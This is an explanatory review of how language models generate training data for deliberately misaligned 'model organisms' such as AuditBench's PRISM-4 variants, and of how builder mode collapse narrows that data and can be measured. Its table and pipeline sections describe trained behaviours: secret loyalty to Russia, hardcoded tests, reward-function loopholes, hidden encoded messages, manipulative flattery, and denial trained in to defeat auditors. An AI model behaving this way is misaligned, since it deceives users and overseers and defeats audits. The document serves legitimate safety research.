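# Homogeneity and Mode Collapse in Model-Generated Training Data for Misaligned Model Organisms

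## How a language model writes the training data for a model organism

In AI safety research, a model organism is a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known fault, so that they can study it and test methods for detecting or removing it. The fault, or target behaviour, can be as mild as flattering the user or as serious as a secret loyalty to a foreign government. The term comes from biology, where laboratories keep mice with a particular disease to study that disease. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the speaker makes the same comparison and adds that model organisms can serve as test cases once developers learn how to argue that a very advanced system is safe.

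A model organism learns its target behaviour from text, often millions of words of it. Another language model, called the builder model, now writes most of that text. This is cheap and quick, but if a single builder or a few models from one company write all the examples, the examples may be more alike than the misbehaviour of real systems would be, and the organism may then be a poor stand-in for those systems.

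No published experiment appears to have changed only the builder model and compared the resulting organisms. The argument therefore rests on separate evidence about whether builders repeat themselves, whether the repetition reaches the organism, and whether it misleads the people who test methods on that organism. How researchers produce the data comes first, because it determines where a builder can repeat itself.

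### Why build a faulty model, and why generate its data

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), researchers at Anthropic argued for deliberately building misaligned models to study. They wrote that the field had almost no strong empirical evidence about the failures that most worried researchers, such as a model that performs well in training in order to be deployed and then pursues something else. A model that deceives well will evade detection methods, so researchers who wait for one to turn up may never learn that they have found it. If they build the deceptive model themselves, they know in advance that it is deceptive and can check whether a method detects it. Anthropic later applied this idea by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams of researchers to investigate it blind.

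The 2023 paper also ranked demonstrations by realism. In the least realistic, a model shows the behaviour because somebody trained or prompted it to, which proves only that the behaviour is possible. At the second level, the behaviour emerges in a setup that makes it likely. At the third, it emerges under ordinary training, and at the highest, it emerges even though the developers tried to discourage it. Organisms trained on generated examples of their own fault belong to the lowest level, since the examples show the fault explicitly.

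Training a model organism can take so much text that generating it with a language model is one of the few practical options. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that a model typically starts to act on an implanted false fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their main runs used 40,000 documents. Generating that many costs about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and about $16 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. The text may also have to describe things that don't exist. For example, an organism that plays a fictional AI system needs documents about that system, and there are none on the web to collect.

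### Two training methods and two kinds of collapse

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen body of text. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains the model on generated articles, reports and other documents that describe a fact or behaviour as true. The organism learns to predict the text of these documents, as it did with web pages in its original training, and then tends to act as they describe. Slocum and colleagues mix in an equal number of ordinary web documents and put a tag in front of each synthetic one, because otherwise the model brings up the implanted fact when asked unrelated questions. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call SDF the standard tool for deliberately setting a model's beliefs.

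Transcript distillation trains the organism on demonstrations of the target behaviour. The builder plays an assistant that has the behaviour, researchers save the conversations, and the organism learns to produce the assistant's turns.

A dataset produced by either method is homogeneous when its items are very similar in wording, situation, behaviour or motive. Mode collapse is a generator's tendency to return the same few outputs where many would be acceptable. For example, a model asked a hundred times to name a fictional scientist may keep returning the same handful of names, and a dataset full of those names is homogeneous. A dataset can also be homogeneous for other reasons. If researchers tell a builder to put the same claim into every document, the documents will be alike in that respect even if the builder could have written more varied ones.

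Model collapse is a different process from mode collapse. It happens over generations, as developers train each new model on text from the previous one and rare content disappears. Building a model organism involves only one round, in which a language model writes the data and the organism trains on it.

### AuditBench, from a list of behaviours to 56 organisms

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of organisms, their training data and the prompts used to generate that data. The organisms were made to test auditing agents, which are language-model agents that question or inspect an organism to find its hidden behaviour. Most are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct trained to play PRISM-4, a fictional system from a fictional company called Nexus Research. Each has one of fourteen target behaviours.

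| Behaviour | What the organism does |
|---|---|
| Animal Welfare | Cares strongly about animals and withholds information from users who might harm them |
| Contextual Optimism | Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally |
| Defend Objects | Grows more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects |
| Defer-To-Users | Goes along with users who are wrong, even egregiously |
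| Hardcode Test Cases | Hardcodes the tests for an impossible programming problem and presents the result as a full solution |
| Increasing Pep | Becomes drastically peppier as a conversation goes on |
| Self Promotion | Summarises information in subtly self-promoting ways |
| Data Poisoning | Hides encoded messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes it is generating synthetic data |
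| Hallucinates Citations | Invents references when users ask for sources on AI safety |
| Reward Wireheading | Leaves exploitable loopholes in the reward functions it writes |
| Secret Loyalty | Subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions |
| Flattery | Always flatters the user, in a way that suits the conversation |
| Emotional Bond | Secretly wants users to become attached and steers conversations towards that |
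| Anti AI Regulation | Expresses scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up |

For the SDF organisms, Claude Opus 4.1 takes a description of a behaviour and writes a "universe context", a fictional narrative in which researchers discover the behaviour in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts, each describing a specific way the behaviour shows itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku then expands this material using Slocum and colleagues' generator, which works in stages to make the documents more varied. It lists types of document, such as news articles and academic papers, then lists ideas for documents of each type, then writes and revises each document. This produces 40,000 documents per behaviour, or 560,000 for all fourteen. At Slocum and colleagues' price, all of them would cost roughly $1,100.

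Generating the transcripts takes more steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invents 3,000 scenarios for each behaviour, including some that should clearly elicit it and some that are borderline. It turns each scenario into a plan with an opening message and three to five follow-up ideas, then plays the user in a two-turn conversation. A "helpful-only" Claude Sonnet, a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, plays the assistant. It is told to pretend to be PRISM-4, display the behaviour in the relevant context, and deny everything if challenged. The researchers add 3,000 ordinary conversations, in which the same Claude responds to prompts from the existing UltraChat collection, so that the organism will behave normally on most inputs.

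Organisms made this way often confess when asked directly, which makes them too easy to catch. The team therefore adds a round of training against confession. Sonnet 4.5 writes prompts designed to extract an admission from the Claude that is playing PRISM-4, a classifier flags the replies that reveal the behaviour, and a language model rewrites them without the admission. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the organism on the cleaned replies. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from good and bad examples, also uses the original confessions as the bad ones. Both kinds of training include 1,000 of the earlier demonstrations, so that the organism keeps its behaviour while learning to hide it. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of training against confession give 56 organisms.

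Organisms can readily pick up flaws in their training data, as an error in the KTO data showed. An average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply, and the organisms learned to continue past the end of their answers and write the user's next message. On a targeted test, a classifier flagged this in 66.3% of the worst-affected organism's responses, and in 0.6% after Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data and retrained. They found the problem only after the first round of training, when they scanned 11,060 transcripts for behaviour nobody had planted. A stock plot or an overused phrase would be harder to catch in such a scan, because the organism would still seem to be working.

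Some oddities come from the training procedure, though. Nutter and colleagues retrained four of the AuditBench behaviours to study the effect of applying SDF to a finished assistant, which is common practice and is what AuditBench does. The resulting organisms started to treat unrelated fictional things as real. Those built on Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, against 3% for the original model. The figure fell to 18% when the team instead trained the base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant, and then added the learned change to the assistant.

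### Who decided what

People and models share the authorship of this data, and the division differs from step to step.

| Step | Model that writes | What the researchers fixed | What they left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative and key facts | Claude Opus 4.1 | The behaviour, the names PRISM-4 and Nexus Research, the outline of the plot, an example to imitate | The specific ways the behaviour shows itself, the supporting characters and events |
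| Documents | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The number of documents and the order of the stages | Document types, ideas and wording |
| Scenarios and user messages | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The number of scenarios, two turns each, a casual tone | The situations, the users and their questions |
| Assistant messages | Helpful-only Claude Sonnet | The behaviour, the PRISM-4 identity, complete denial | How the behaviour sounds and which excuses the assistant offers |

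The researchers constrained the builder, Opus 4.1, most when it wrote the narratives. They gave it a single worked example and told it to imitate the style. In the example, an Oxford team discovers strange biases in the AI industry's reward models (the models that score outputs during training), other laboratories confirm the finding, and a late-night television host jokes about it. The researchers also specified that PRISM-4 comes out in mid-2025, that researchers notice the behaviour, that it is unintended and that PRISM-4 will not admit to it. Every key fact had to state the behaviour outright. The example and instructions therefore gave all fourteen narratives most of the same plot, and 40,000 documents derive from each narrative.

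Researchers have a good reason to ask for such similar documents. When Slocum and colleagues revised a set of poor documents in different ways, making them more consistent with the universe context and more direct about the claim substantially improved how well the belief was implanted, while making them more realistic mattered much less. Variety among the documents also helps, but mainly with how far the organism carries the belief beyond direct questions. A researcher who only wants to instil the behaviour therefore has little incentive to reduce repetition.

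The AuditBench team had evidently seen some of Opus's default habits, because they presented several of their rules to it as feedback on its earlier writing. One of these rules is "Avoid slop," but that concerns quality, and it may or may not have worked. The team's published checks test whether the organisms show their behaviour, confess, still follow instructions, or have picked up unplanned habits, but they do not measure how similar the 40,000 documents are to one another.

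Like AuditBench, three other recent pipelines follow the same general recipe and use a single company's model family from the document types onwards. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 writes the universe context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes document types and Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) divides the work between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Its final edit also removes hedging, so here too the researchers asked for some of the uniformity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to produce 75 document types for each of 11 key facts and 40 ideas for each type, or 33,000 ideas in total. Four pipelines are a small sample, but in this sample the newer projects have changed model versions more readily than they have combined models from different companies.

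Researchers can also reuse a dataset to train organisms on other models. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same data to train a second set of organisms on Qwen3-14B, and Nutter and colleagues also trained the Animal Welfare behaviour into DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Training a different model on the same dataset does not make the text more varied.

### Four levels at which the data can be narrow

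A dataset can be varied in one respect and monotonous in another, so it helps to separate four levels.

Homogeneity is easiest to see in wording, which includes favourite phrases, sentence patterns and ways of laying out an answer. Slocum and colleagues print a sample chat meant to teach a model that cakes bake at 450°F. The assistant calls this temperature "not a suggestion, but an established technical protocol" and, shortly after, "not just a temperature, but a precise thermal engineering approach". One chat is weak evidence about a whole corpus, but wording is narrow when a pattern like this repeats over thousands of items.

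The situation covers who is talking to the assistant, what they want and the setting. AuditBench confined each scenario to a single conversation and ran it for two turns, which is awkward for Increasing Pep, a behaviour defined by how the assistant changes over a conversation. Within those limits, Sonnet 4.5 chose the situations. If it favours certain professions or kinds of problem, most of the organism's training will be on those.

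Within one organism, the range of things the assistant does is limited by about ten key facts. The 40,000 documents elaborate on these facts, so any form of the behaviour that Opus left off its list is unlikely to appear. Across the set, the range is limited by the list of fourteen behaviours. Flattery, Defer-To-Users, Contextual Optimism and Emotional Bond all relate to pleasing the user or winning them over. None of the fourteen is the failure described at greatest length in the 2023 paper, in which a model behaves well throughout training and pursues a different goal once it is deployed. The researchers chose the behaviours, so a more inventive builder would not have filled this gap.

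AuditBench specifies motive, the reason behind the act, least. The short descriptions of Animal Welfare and Emotional Bond mention something the model cares about or wants, but most of the others name only an act. The narratives describe the behaviour as unintended by the developers but don't explain why PRISM-4 does it. In the transcripts, the researchers told the helpful-only Claude that it was taking part in an auditing game and should offer "believable alternative explanations" if a user noticed a pattern. Any further reasons in the data are therefore largely the builder's inventions. They are also hard to check by reading the conversations, since an assistant that flatters to get a good rating may use exactly the same words as one that flatters to keep a lonely user coming back.

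## Why one model's samples resemble each other

AuditBench left the motives, the excuses and most of the situations to the builder, so mode collapse in the builder can narrow all three. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a model for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three stories they print, a woman called Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam is trying to work out why.

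Some of this repetition comes from how developers train the model. They usually turn a base model into an assistant in stages. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers teaches it to follow instructions, and preference training then makes it more likely to give answers that raters prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict the ratings, then train the assistant to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant on pairs of better and worse answers. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

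The rest of the repetition comes from how researchers call the finished model, and a better-trained builder would not remove it.

### How preference training sharpens a model's favourites

A model in preference training could earn a high reward by producing a few well-rated phrases and nothing else. To discourage this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. Training then looks for the probabilities π that maximise

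average reward − β × divergence from π_ref

Here π_ref(y) is the probability the reference model assigns to answer y, and β is the weight of the penalty. The divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers sampled from the trained model.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. The quantity r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where r(y) is the reward, must therefore be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

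π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The trained model keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. DPO is meant to reach the same solution. Two answers with exactly the same reward keep their original probability ratio, so this step does not by itself narrow the choice among equally good answers.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the raters narrow it. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, which the paper calls typicality bias, and a base model's probability for a text is a rough measure of how familiar the text is. The reward then has two parts,

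r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the solution gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1+α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, the last factor is constant and drops out. This leaves the reference model's distribution raised to a power greater than one, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

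Suppose a builder has to give a reason why an assistant flatters its users, and four reasons would be equally good. The starting percentages below are invented, and the exponent is 3, so α is twice β.

| Motive for flattering the user | Reference model | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| To get a good rating | 40% | 64% |
| To keep the user coming back | 30% | 27% |
| To avoid an argument | 20% | 8% |
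| To gain influence over the user's decisions | 10% | 1% |
| Effective number of motives | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The effective number of motives is the exponential of the distribution's entropy, or the number of equally common motives that would give the same diversity. It falls by a third, but the rarest motive, arguably the one a safety researcher would most want in the data, loses nine-tenths of its share.

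To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful. In four other preference datasets, raters chose the more probable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the four, UltraFeedback, so training on AI feedback may not avoid the problem.

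This is good evidence that the bias exists, but equally correct answers can differ in quality. The raters may have preferred the more probable answer because it was clearer.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the estimates of α come from the average log-probability per token. If raters respond to the average, the amount added to the exponent for answers of equal length is α/β divided by the number of tokens. With α at 0.57, β at 0.1 and answers of 200 tokens, the exponent is 6.7 if raters respond to the whole-answer log-probability and 1.03 if they respond to the average. An exponent of 1.03 would hardly change the table above. The HelpSteer result therefore supports the direction of the sharpening, but evidence that it is large has to come from measurements of trained models.

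Preference training can narrow a model's output even when nobody prefers familiar text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) analyses a population that disagrees about two outputs. The trained model's probability for each is proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β), where p is the share of people who prefer it. If the reference model gives two synonyms equal probability, 60% of people prefer the first, and β is 0.1, the trained model will use the first about 98% of the time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) makes the more general claim that the objective produces collapse by construction, whichever algorithm optimises it. According to *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), reinforcement learning on checkable tasks adds another bias, because the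 correct solutions that gain the most probability are those already likely under the base model.

### How much of the narrowness comes from the base model

All these accounts start from a reference model that is already skewed towards certain outputs. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that this skew explains most of the similarity between samples, and that later training mainly reveals or amplifies it.

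Researchers gave 100 open-ended prompts to models from two open families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training, and sampled 50 answers to each prompt. Answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the average similarity between answers (the cosine of their embeddings, where 1 means the same direction) was 0.79 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.82 after preference training with DPO, and 0.83 at the end of training. Much of the similarity therefore arises before preference training. The comparison left out base models because they do not reliably follow instructions, so it cannot show whether the similarity arises before supervised fine-tuning.

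In a second experiment, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. The most common image for each topic still appeared in 39% of the answers on average. More than half of the answers about time described it as a river, and about a fifth of those about doubt used its most common image, a shadow. The fine-tuning data contained neither image. When they added one example per topic using the image that was already most common, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. When the added example used an implausible image, such as time as a sandwich, the model never learned to use it. Repeating the sandwich example five to seven times did teach it, so the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning cannot introduce convergence holds only when the data contains very few examples of the new image.

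The most direct evidence comes from base models with no fine-tuning. Given the plain opening "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama 3.1 8B produced varied images. When the assistant-like phrase "Sure! Happy to help." came first, 87% of its metaphors for time were rivers. After three well-known metaphors as examples, 82% were rivers, but after three less conventional ones only 27% were, with most of the rest spread over 26 other images. The base model can evidently produce both a narrow and a wide range of answers, and text that sounds like an assistant tends to produce the narrow range.

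Two other papers measured the diversity of the base model and the later training stages on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues used poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used 15 tasks and several versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The table gives the share of the base model's diversity in meaning that remains after each stage.

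| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B, poems | 100% | 46% | 24% |
| Olmo 3 Think | 100% | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 100% | 62% | 39% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss of diversity in Olmo 3 Think, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct. DPO accounts for about 6% of the total in Olmo 3 Think and around a third in the other two. So even in the paper that attributes the loss to typicality bias, the larger drop comes before preference training begins.

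These figures also suggest that the base model alone doesn't determine how diverse the samples are. The Think version learned from reasoning traces written by only two other models. The Instruct version learned from a broader mix and kept much more diversity through that stage. It even recovered some of the diversity lost by the Think model, which was its starting point. Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and these kept 93% of the base model's diversity. On creative writing, though, they did no better than the base model, while the fully trained versions beat it more than 97% of the time, so some of the variety lost in full training was presumably bad writing.

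Fine-tuning can also make a model's output more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small assistants on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the four models gave matching answers to the same question 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models' solutions were initially more varied than people's, and training on human solutions made them less varied. Supervised fine-tuning seems to reproduce the spread of its training data, so a large drop in variety at that stage suggests that the data lacks variety.

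Preference training still tends to reduce variety. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared five pairs of models on tasks such as choosing a colour to go with a word. Only one model in each pair had been trained on preferences, and that model was generally less varied.

On this evidence, many of a model's favourite outputs come from the base model, supervised fine-tuning causes most of the narrowing, and preference training adds an amount that varies by model. The argument that pretraining is the main cause is weaker, because it rests on five metaphor topics and small models, and the favourite image sometimes changed between the base model and the finished assistant. None of these comparisons includes a Claude model, so it is unknown how much each stage contributes in the Claude model used to build AuditBench.

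The loss of diversity can be hard to notice. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's stories had a much more varied vocabulary than the base model's but were much more alike in meaning. A researcher who skims a few hundred generated conversations could easily mistake varied wording for varied content.

### Why a higher temperature helps little

The obvious remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely next token. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If each motive in the earlier example were a single token and no other tokens existed, a temperature of 3 would undo the exponent of 3 and restore the original 40, 30, 20 and 10%.

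A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of other tokens, though, and a higher temperature raises their probability too. Suppose 50,000 unsuitable tokens share 0.1% of the probability. They would have about 21% at a temperature of 1.5 and about 98% at a temperature of 3. The builder would get gibberish long before recovering the rare motives.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of mode collapse, such as GPT-5.5 repeatedly answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Across 14 models, the paper traces the problem to next-token distributions with a few very likely continuations and a long tail that mixes good and bad tokens. Raising the temperature shifts probability away from the most likely continuations, but much of it goes to the bad tokens.

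Samplers often try to avoid this by keeping only the tokens above some rank or probability. But good tokens don't reliably rank above bad ones, so a strict cutoff discards good tokens and a loose one admits bad ones. The losses multiply over the length of a text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if many positions force this trade-off, any cutoff that keeps nearly all outputs valid can reach only a share of the valid texts, and that share shrinks exponentially with the number of such positions. Larger models did only slightly better.

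Raising the temperature makes samples somewhat less alike. The note *Generative AI mode collapse*, on the writer Gwern's website, goes too far in claiming that preference training makes the setting useless because the distribution is the same at every temperature. When Fortier and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 1.2, the most common metaphor's average share fell from 39% to 28%, though the same metaphor remained the most common for all five topics. Murthy and colleagues went as high as 2.0 and also tried giving the model different personas, but no model came near human diversity.

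One model's samples may resemble each other partly because the model narrows its options early. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the effective number of plausible next steps as a model writes, and finds that assistant training concentrates probability especially sharply near the beginning of an answer. Reasoning step by step before answering extends the effect to later positions and makes the output less sensitive to sampling settings. Once a story has opened with Elara's empty side of the bed, it can develop in only a few ways, even if the model chooses later words more freely.

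### Separate calls and early choices

A model doesn't remember its earlier outputs between calls, whereas a person writing 3,000 scenarios would remember the first hundred and get bored of them. Unless researchers paste earlier outputs into the prompt, each call with the same prompt is an independent draw from the same distribution. In the flattery example, two calls would produce the same motive 30% of the time before sharpening and 49% after.

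Asking for a list in one call reduces repetition within that list, but not across calls, because the model's context includes only the items already written in the current call. Zhang and colleagues found that quality falls when a single call has to produce too many items, so a large dataset still needs many calls, and a fully collapsed model would return the same list each time. Their remedy, which asks for several answers with a probability for each, changes what the model writes within a call but doesn't give it access to the output of other calls.

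The order of the work can matter even more than the number of calls. In a pipeline like AuditBench's, the broadest choices are made first and only a few times, and all the later work builds on them. If the builder chooses a given motive 1% of the time and the pipeline starts from 75 independent top-level ideas, the chance that none of them contains the motive is 0.99^75, or about 47%. In that case, if the later stages only elaborate on those ideas, the motive will be missing from the whole dataset, however large it is. Choosing a motive separately for each of 40,000 documents would produce about 400 documents with the rare one.

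Sharpening and inheritance make each other worse. Before sharpening, the rarest motive in the table had a 10% share, and the chance of missing it in 75 draws would have been about 1 in 2,700. After sharpening, its share is 1%, and the chance of missing it is almost even. A researcher would then need 299 independent top-level draws to be 95% sure of including it.

AuditBench made far fewer than that, because all the documents for a behaviour derive from one narrative. If that narrative gave only one motive, a single draw would have excluded all the less likely ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku could still have added other motives when it wrote the documents, but researchers have a reason to discourage that, because Slocum and colleagues found that consistent documents implant a belief better.

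## How diversity in a synthetic dataset is measured

A pipeline like AuditBench's can generate 40,000 documents from one narrative without exact duplicates, so checking for duplicates would not reveal whether they all give the same motive. Researchers need several measures of diversity because documents can be worded differently but mean the same thing, and a comparison of meaning can still miss a shared motive.

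*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) divides diversity into three components, following earlier work outside computer science. Variety is the number of categories in a dataset, balance is how evenly the items fall into them, and disparity is how much the categories differ from one another. A flattery dataset with twenty motives has high variety, but its balance is poor if 95% of the conversations use one motive, and its disparity is low if all twenty are versions of wanting a good rating.

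### Wording

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which introduces a software package for such measures, joins all the texts together and defines n-gram diversity as

NGD = sum over n = 1 to 4 of (number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams)

The maximum is 4, which a dataset reaches only if no word occurs twice.

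BLEU is a machine translation score for how much a text overlaps with a reference. Self-BLEU scores each text against the rest of the collection and averages the results, so a high value means the texts are alike. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes that the computation required grows with the square of the number of texts. A dataset of 40,000 documents contains about 800 million pairs, so in practice researchers have to use a sample.

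The compression ratio takes much less computation. Researchers join the texts, compress them with gzip and divide the original size by the compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity. However, gzip finds repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, which is a dozen or so documents of 500 tokens. A phrase that recurs once every hundred documents will therefore hardly affect the ratio, and reordering the documents can change the result. A compressor that searches further back is a better choice for a large dataset.

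Self-repetition catches phrases that recur far apart in a dataset. For each text, it counts how many other texts contain each four-word run, sums the counts, adds one and takes the logarithm. The dataset's score is the average over its texts. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared diversity scores on news summaries from six models. The compression ratio largely duplicated the other n-gram scores, but self-repetition and self-BLEU added information, so the paper recommends reporting all three.

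A dataset can also repeat grammatical patterns without repeating exact phrases. The two "not this, but that" phrases in Slocum and colleagues' sample chat about baking share few words, but both contain the sequence article, noun, comma, conjunction, article, as in "a suggestion, but an". *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) calls such a sequence a syntactic template if it recurs often enough in a corpus. Its procedure labels every word with its part of speech, then finds the most frequent sequences of four to eight labels. The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template. Templates per token is the average number of templates in a text divided by the average text length. Researchers can also compute a compression ratio on the labels alone.

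Templates persist when researchers adjust the sampling settings. Shaib and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter OLMo summarise film reviews, and about 97% of the summaries contained a six-label template at every temperature they tried. Because the procedure counts the 100 most frequent sequences in any corpus as templates, a rate like this is meaningful only when compared with the rate for another corpus of the same size, measured with the same cutoff.

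Length distorts most of these scores. In the news data, the journalists' full articles averaged 452 words and had an n-gram diversity of 2.64, while GPT-4's summaries of them averaged 55 words and scored 3.12. Longer texts reuse more words and phrases, so they score lower even if their style is just as varied. The same will happen in organism data if one builder is wordier than another. Researchers can cut all the texts to the same length. When *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* did this, the models' summaries were less diverse than the human ones on both compression ratio and self-BLEU. Researchers can also control length during generation, as *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did by matching the lengths of generated YouTube comments to those of human comments.

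### Meaning

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The usual summary is the average cosine similarity over all pairs,

mean similarity = 2/(n(n−1)) × sum over pairs i < j of cos(x_i, x_j)

where x_i is the vector for text i. This is the measure that Fortier and colleagues used to compare stages of training.

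The average distance between texts can be high even when many of them are duplicates. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, give the example of 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The average distance between the points is greatest when four are at each corner, where it reaches 0.91, compared with 0.71 when they are spread evenly over the square. Researchers who selected documents to maximise average distance could therefore end up with a few groups of duplicates.

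The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, handles this case better. Researchers first build a table K with the similarity of every pair of the n texts, with 1 for each text compared with itself. They divide K by n and find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. Each eigenvalue is the weight of one independent direction in which the texts vary. The eigenvalues are never negative and sum to one, so they behave like the shares of different types in a population. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

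Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Take four documents that form two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs. The table is

| | A | A | B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing the eigenvalues by 4 gives ½, ½, 0 and 0. The entropy of these values is log 2, so the score is 2, which matches the number of different documents.

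If every pair in a set of 100 documents has a similarity of 0.9, one eigenvalue is (1 + 99 × 0.9)/100 = 0.901 and represents what all the documents share. The other 99 are each (1 − 0.9)/100 = 0.001 and represent the small differences between them. The large eigenvalue contributes 0.094 to the entropy and the small ones together contribute 0.684, for a total of 0.778, and exp(0.778) is about 2.2. By this measure, the 100 documents are about as diverse as two completely different ones.

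| 100 documents | Mean similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair at 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Two piles of 50 identical documents, with nothing in common between piles | 0.495 | 2 |
| Every pair at 0.495 | 0.495 | 20 |
| Nothing in common between any two | 0 | 100 |

The second and third datasets have the same mean similarity, but their Vendi scores differ by a factor of ten.

The score also grows with the number of documents. If 1,000 documents all had pairwise similarities of 0.9, the score would be about 2.8. With cosine similarity, this growth eventually stops because an embedding has a fixed number of dimensions. In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) found that the score for a set of photographs had almost settled at 5,000 images, using an embedding with 768 dimensions. With a Gaussian similarity function, which has no such limit, the score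 was still rising at 20,000. Comparisons therefore need samples of equal size and the same similarity function. Cosine similarity also makes it practical to score all 40,000 documents at once, because Friedman and Dieng show that the eigenvalues can then be computed from a table only as wide as the embedding.

Small differences in the Vendi score mean little. Mironov and Prokhorenkova describe three items for which moving one further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916, though a diversity measure should rise. They propose that a good measure should rise when any distance between items grows, rate a duplicate as worse than any new item, and change smoothly with the distances. None of the existing measures they examine meets all three requirements. They construct two that do, but both take too long to compute to be practical.

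Su and colleagues compared 21 embedding-based measures. They built sets of 10,000 items that differed only in variety, balance or disparity, across five levels, and checked whether each measure ranked the levels correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average rank correlation was 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings, and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Average distance did about half as well on these sentences as on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Its poor performance depends partly on the embedding model, since it did reasonably well on variety and balance with one alternative model. The test also used single sentences, so the ranking may be different for whole documents or conversations. The Vendi score did less well than Graph Entropy but is easier to interpret because it is an effective number.

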